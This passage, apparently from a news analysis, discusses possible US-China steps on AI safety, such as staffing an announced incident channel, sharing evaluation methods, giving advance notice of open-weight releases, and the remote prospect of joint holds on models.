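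The most realistic step for the United States and China is to finish setting up the channel they have announced. They could name its staff, agree on a few examples of reportable incidents and run a drill. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. A method for measuring hacking ability on old models would qualify. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, although unresolved tariff issues may take up much of their time.

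Advance notice of a dangerous release would be harder, because it would reveal to a rival what a company has built and when the company will sell it. Such notice could start with open-weight models, since their developers are about to give them to everyone anyway.

Parallel or joint holds look out of reach for now. Trump has publicly rejected global rules, Bessent treats the American lead as a form of defence, and China has not said that it would delay a model for anyone else's benefit. A serious attack on both countries using the same model could change that quickly, but officials would then have to work with whatever contacts, tests and definitions they had already agreed on.
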